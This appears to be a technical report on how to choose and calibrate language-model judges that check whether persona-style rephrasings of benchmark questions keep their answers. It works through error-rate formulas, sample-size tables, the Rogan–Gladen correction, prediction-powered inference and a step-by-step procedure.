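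maximum FPR = (1 − FNR) × [*t* / (1 − *t*)] × [(1 − *b*) / *b*]

For a tolerance of 1% and no false negatives, this gives a maximum false-positive rate of 9.1% when a tenth of the rephrasings are bad and 2.4% when three-tenths are. The right tolerance depends on the size of the effect under study. If models score 75% on sound items and zero on unanswerable ones, making 1% of the items unanswerable lowers the score by 0.75 points. That hardly matters for a 20-point gap between personas, but it could matter on a leaderboard where scores are close. When Truong and colleagues simulated the public DS-1000 rankings, a five-point change moved a model by up to 16 places.

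### When a strict judge is worth its cost

Truong and colleagues could prioritize a low FPR because they had up to 1,200 rewrites of each text. Adding more rewrites reduces the noise from random false negatives but not the bias from false positives.

To compare a strict judge with a lenient one, put a cost on each error:

expected cost per item = *b* × FPR × (cost of a bad item kept) + (1 − *b*) × FNR × (cost of a good item lost)

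Suppose a strict judge has an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 20%, and a lenient one has an FPR of 13% and an FNR of 2%. If 10% of the rephrasings are bad, the strict judge is better only when keeping a bad rephrasing does at least 15 times as much harm as losing a good one. If 30% are bad, the threshold falls to 3.8 times. The threshold is higher when bad rephrasings are rare because the strict judge then has few to catch and many good ones to lose.

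When lost items are easy to replace, a false negative only means one more call to the rewriter, and the strict judge is clearly better. When they can't be replaced, false negatives and false positives can be compared by how much error they add to the final score. The typical error below is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. It assumes that 10% of the rephrasings are bad, that models score 75% on good ones and zero on bad ones, and that the judges' false negatives occur at random.

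| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid share | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Good items kept | 80% | 98% |
| Typical error with 50 rephrasings | 7.2 points | 6.7 points |
| Typical error with 200 | 3.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Typical error with 10,000 | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |

The lenient judge has the smaller error when there are fewer than about 400 rephrasings, but only slightly, so scarce data alone is a fairly weak reason to tolerate false positives.

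A better reason is that the losses may fall on one group. Of the 14 personas that Truong and colleagues list as the worst performers across all three benchmarks, nine are described as "less than high school-educated" and four as elderly. A judge that tends to reject good rewrites in those personas' styles removes evidence where the study most needs it. Generating more rewrites wouldn't help much, since the judge would keep rejecting the same kind. A researcher in this position should first look for a low FNR in each style, then have people read some of the accepted texts to deal with the extra false positives.

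Items are also lost when the rephrasing model refuses them. Gemma-3-27b refused to rephrase 21% of the texts from CosmosQA and 10% of those from DS-1000, but none from CoQA. These refusals seem to have depended more on the text than on the persona. The model refused the same 18% of CosmosQA texts under most personas, and it refused more than half of the texts it was given under only 2% of personas. If the judge's FNR were 20%, about 63% of the good CosmosQA material would remain after rephrasing and judging (0.79 × 0.80).

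### The 75% rule

Truong and colleagues filtered whole texts, keeping those with at least 75% of their questions accepted, partly because this made it simpler to combine two judges' verdicts.

This rule can undo most of the filtering, even with a perfect judge. Suppose each question in a 20-question text has an independent 10% chance of losing its answer in the rewrite. A perfect judge would then keep 99% of the texts, and 9.8% of the questions in them would be unanswerable. If the chance were 30%, it would keep 42% of the texts, and 20% of their questions would be unanswerable. Filtering questions individually, with a judge as fallible as Gemma-3-27b, would leave 1.4% of the kept questions unanswerable in the first case and 5.3% in the second.

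The rule does better when the losses cluster, as they would if the rewriter ruined a few texts and left the others intact. It then has to reject the ruined ones, and the judge's false positives can prevent this. A text with 12 answerable questions out of 20 should fail, but it passes if the judge accepts all 12 and wrongly accepts at least three of the other eight. With independent errors, the probability is

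1 − Σ (8 choose *k*) × FPR^*k* × (1 − FPR)^(8 − *k*), summed over *k* = 0, 1, 2

Here are the results for four texts with 20 questions each, assuming no false negatives:

| Questions truly answerable | Passes at FPR 3% | Passes at FPR 13% | Passes at FPR 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 17% | 57% | 92% |
| 13 | 2% | 23% | 77% |
| 12 | 0.1% | 7% | 57% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 25% |

The judge's errors on the same text may not be independent. In the extreme case, where it accepts either all of a text's bad questions or none, every text in the table passes with a probability equal to the FPR. At an FPR of 13%, the text with 12 answerable questions would then be more likely to pass than if errors were independent, and the text with 14 would be much less likely to.

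The rule is also much stricter for texts with few questions. CosmosQA has one to four per text, and DS-1000 has one or two. For a text with three or fewer questions, "at least 75%" means all of them. A judge with an FNR of 10% would then discard 27% of texts with three sound questions, but 1% of texts with 20.

For DS-1000 and most CosmosQA texts, the rule is therefore nearly the same as filtering questions individually, and Truong and colleagues, as expected, saw no meaningful difference there. Their CoQA result, which they report without figures, is more reassuring because it suggests that either few unanswerable questions remained in the accepted texts or those questions lowered every persona's score by about the same amount. I would still filter questions individually in a new project, since it takes no extra calls to the judge.

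### How many altered answers to test

If a judge makes no errors on *n* altered answers, its FPR is below *p* with 95% confidence when

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

To show that the FPR is below 1%, a tester needs 299 altered answers without a single error. This is a one-sided limit, so the numbers are a little lower than for the two-sided intervals on the 77 CoQA answers. The test can also allow a few errors if it is larger:

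| Claim | No errors allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| FPR below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| FPR below 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| FPR below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the column before seeing any results, because adding items after the first error until the judge passes would invalidate the 95% figure.

Good judges often fail the smallest version of a test. A judge with a true FPR of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 299 items, and a 39% chance of making at most two on 628. To show that a judge's FPR is below a limit, a tester needs either a judge whose FPR is well below it or a much larger test.

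Few filters need an FPR below 1%. For an invalid share of 1%, the FPR limit was 9.1% when a tenth of the rephrasings were bad and 2.4% when three-tenths were. Showing that a judge meets these limits takes 32 and 126 altered answers, respectively, with no errors. The limit falls to 1% only when about half the rephrasings are bad. Some margin is sensible because natural errors may be harder to catch than planted ones, but beyond that, testing different kinds of alteration is more useful than adding hundreds more of the same kind. Drawing each altered answer from a different passage also helps, since errors on the same passage tend to occur together.

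Measuring the FNR requires a separate sample of good rephrasings that a person has read. If the judge rejects 10 out of 100, the exact 95% confidence interval is 4.9% to 17.6%. That is usually precise enough for choosing a judge, but not for the correction below.

### Correcting a measured rate

All of the formulas so far require *b*, the share of bad rephrasings, which nobody knows at the start. A researcher can estimate it from the judge's acceptance rate if the error rates are known. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Applied to rephrasings, the Rogan–Gladen estimator is

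share of good rephrasings = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for language-model judges in a November 2025 paper. Their example is a judge with an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 10%. If it accepts 600 of 1,000 items, the corrected share of good items is (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10), or 50%. This judge's acceptance rate is higher than the true share of good items when that share is below 75%, and lower when it is above 75%.

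The correction also widens the interval, because the error rates are estimates. If those rates came from 100 good and 100 bad items, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from 39% to 60%. The usual interval around the raw figure would run from 57% to 63% and exclude the true value.

By the same calculation, if a filter's judge has an FPR of 13% and an FNR of 5% and accepts 85% of the rephrasings, then *b*, the invalid share of all the rephrasings, is about 12.2%. The invalid share of the accepted ones is 0.122 × 0.13 / 0.85, or about 1.9%.

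### Which labels the correction needs

To estimate *b*, a researcher mostly needs labelled good items, whereas a test with altered answers produces labelled bad ones. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive the best split between the two as

good : bad = (1 − *b*) × √[FNR(1 − FNR)] : *b* × √[FPR(1 − FPR)]

If 10% of rephrasings are bad and the judge has an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 5%, good rephrasings should get about 12 times as many labels as bad ones, or 185 out of 200. Good rephrasings are far more common, so an error in the FNR estimate shifts the acceptance rate more than an equal error in the FPR estimate.

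The same problem appears in *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which uses a judge to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit. In that paper, a "positive" is an answer that the judge flags as wrong, so its true positive rate is 1 − FPR in this report, and its false positive rate is the FNR. The paper calculates how often the judge would flag answers as wrong if the failure rate were exactly at the limit, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty.

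Suppose a researcher wants to certify that a rewriter spoils fewer than 10% of its texts, using a judge with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 5%. If exactly 10% were spoiled, the judge would reject 13.5% of rephrasings (0.05 + 0.85 × 0.10). If those error rates were known exactly, a rejection rate below 12.9% among 10,000 rephrasings would be enough to certify the rewriter. If they were estimated from 100 labelled items of each kind, the rate would have to be below 10.2%, and nearly all of the extra margin comes from uncertainty about the FNR. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap", and more verdicts from the judge would hardly narrow it.

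It may then be simpler for people to read a random sample of rephrasings and count the bad ones. Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches using eight models that checked one another's exam answers, which gave 56 pairs. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, only six pairs needed fewer human labels to correct the judge than to estimate accuracy directly. No pair did on MMMU-Pro, its counterpart with images. Running the judge also costs money, so even in those six pairs it saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pair.

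Their judges had no text that contained the answer, so an entailment judge should do better. Still, high agreement can be misleading with recent models too. When Claude Sonnet 5 checked GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, it was right about 84% of the time. That is barely better than accepting every answer, which would have been right about 81% of the time. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 as a judge accepted 84% of right answers but also 40% of wrong ones.

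Under the formula from Choi and colleagues, the correction reduces the number of labels needed only if both of the judge's error rates are below about 7%, assuming the two rates are equal and 90% of rephrasings are good. This threshold doesn't account for the work of finding enough bad rephrasings to measure the false positive rate. Altered answers avoid that work, but only if the judge accepts them about as often as it accepts real bad rephrasings.

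### When the correction fails

The correction divides by 1 − FPR − FNR, known as Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad items equally often. When *J* is small, the division magnifies every uncertainty in the calculation. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, simulated judges that were right 60% of the time on both good and bad items (*J* = 0.2). In these simulations, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the best alternatives.

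One of these alternatives, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's acceptance rate on all the items and subtracts the average gap between the judge's verdicts and human ones, measured on a random labelled sample. A refined version, PPI++, also adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts get, so if the judge is useless, it uses the human labels alone.

Chen and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They treated a tenth of the votes as labelled and estimated how often Claude Opus 4 beat each of three rivals. The Rogan–Gladen 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so they gave almost no information about the win rates. The PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true value about as often as they should.

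Those judges had a *J* of at most 0.46, because people's preferences are hard to predict. On the altered CoQA answers, Gemma-3-27b had a *J* of 0.87. Dividing by 0.87 widens an interval by only 15%, so using the wrong error rates is a bigger danger with entailment judges.

Correcting a judge's estimate with error rates measured on a different model's answers can make it much less accurate. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large read two models' reasoning on MMLU-Pro biology questions and judge whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and used them to correct the judge's estimate of Gemma 3 12B's accuracy. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%. The judge's raw estimate was 69.9%, and the corrected estimate was 24.4%.

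The judge accepted almost 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction assumed that the judge hardly ever rejected a correct answer, so it attributed Gemma's low acceptance rate to wrong answers. Dividing by Qwen's *J* of 0.38 then enlarged the mistake. Gemma was 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the corrected comparison put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Using Gemma's own error rates didn't give a usable estimate either, since the judge's *J* on Gemma's answers was only 0.09 and the interval ran from 0% to 100%. PPI++ gave 80.7%, with an interval that contained the true value.

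Fiedler derives a formula for the bias. With "real" for the rates on the actual rephrasings and "test" for those on the calibration items, it becomes

bias in the share of good items = [*b* × (FPR real − FPR test) − (1 − *b*) × (FNR real − FNR test)] / *J* test

Suppose a judge has an FPR of 3% and an FNR of zero on altered answers, but an FPR of 16% and an FNR of 10% on real rephrasings, a tenth of which are bad. It accepts 82.6% of the real rephrasings. Correcting that figure with the error rates from altered answers gives an estimate that 82% of the rephrasings are good, when 90% are. Using the same error rates, a researcher would estimate that 0.65% of the accepted rephrasings are bad, about a third of the true 1.9%. The researcher would therefore underestimate the quality of the rewriter and overestimate that of the filtered benchmark.

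### Whether altered answers can supply the rates

A test set of altered answers usually has about as many wrong answers as right ones, while most real rephrasings are good. Lee and colleagues show that this difference doesn't bias the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It does bias prediction-powered inference, which needs a random sample of real items.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator instead requires the judge to make errors at the same rates on the calibration items as on the real ones. Lee and colleagues warn that differences in length, style or prompt type can violate this condition. Altered answers could differ from real rephrasings in all of these ways, and also in the kinds of mistakes they contain. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group and then combining the results. For persona rewrites, the groups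 could be writing styles.

Comparing two judges is an easy way to check the condition. If both judge the same rephrasings, their corrected estimates should agree, because the true share of good items is the same. Suppose Qwen3-32b accepted 85% and Gemma-3-27b accepted 80%. With the rates from the altered CoQA answers, the corrected shares would be 85% and 77%. The correction would widen the gap from 5 to 8 points, so at least one set of rates must be wrong. Gemma did accept fewer items than Qwen in the real pipeline. Agreement wouldn't prove that the rates were right, since both sets could be wrong in the same way.

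Even with suitable calibration items, the correction can make results worse if there are too few of them. Lee and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes to test whether a judge's verdicts ranked six models correctly. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts did so in 86% of trials, but its corrected verdicts did so in only 46%. With four times as many labelled items, the corrected verdicts were right in 75% of trials and the raw ones in 61%. For weaker judges, the correction helped even with the smaller sample.

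Fiedler recommends reporting *J* as a warning sign, and notes that Collot and colleagues (2026) recommend it for choosing judges. *J* suits estimation better than filtering because it gives the two error rates equal weight. In the earlier example, the strict judge has a *J* of 0.78 and the lenient judge 0.85. Choosing by *J* would therefore select the lenient judge, even though it leaves five times as large a share of invalid rephrasings as the strict one.

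### A procedure for choosing a judge

These steps don't depend on any particular model, so they should outlast the models tested so far.

1. Take 100 random rephrasings, check whether each still entails its answer, and count the failures. This gives a first estimate of *b*. If it is above about 20%, try another rewriter before comparing judges. Keep the failures for the test.
2. Decide how many points of spurious score loss the study can tolerate. Divide by the number of points lost when an answer is missing to get the largest acceptable invalid share, then calculate the maximum FPR.
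3. Write altered answers to questions about rephrased texts, with enough of each kind to show that the FPR is below that maximum. Add the failures from the first step, and at least 100 good rephrasings spread over the writing styles in the study.
4. Run several current models, including a small and cheap one, with exactly the prompt and settings that the filter will use. Rule out any model whose upper limit for the FPR is above the maximum, and any that accepts many of the natural failures.
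5. Among the remaining models, choose the one with the lowest FNR in its worst writing style. If several are about equal, take the cheapest.
6. Filter single questions with the chosen judge. Have a person read random samples of accepted and rejected items, and calculate the invalid share from the accepted ones directly. To show that it is below 1%, the reader needs to find no bad items among 299.
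7. Publish the prompt, both error rates with their intervals, the number of items behind each, and the judge's acceptance rate for every writing style.
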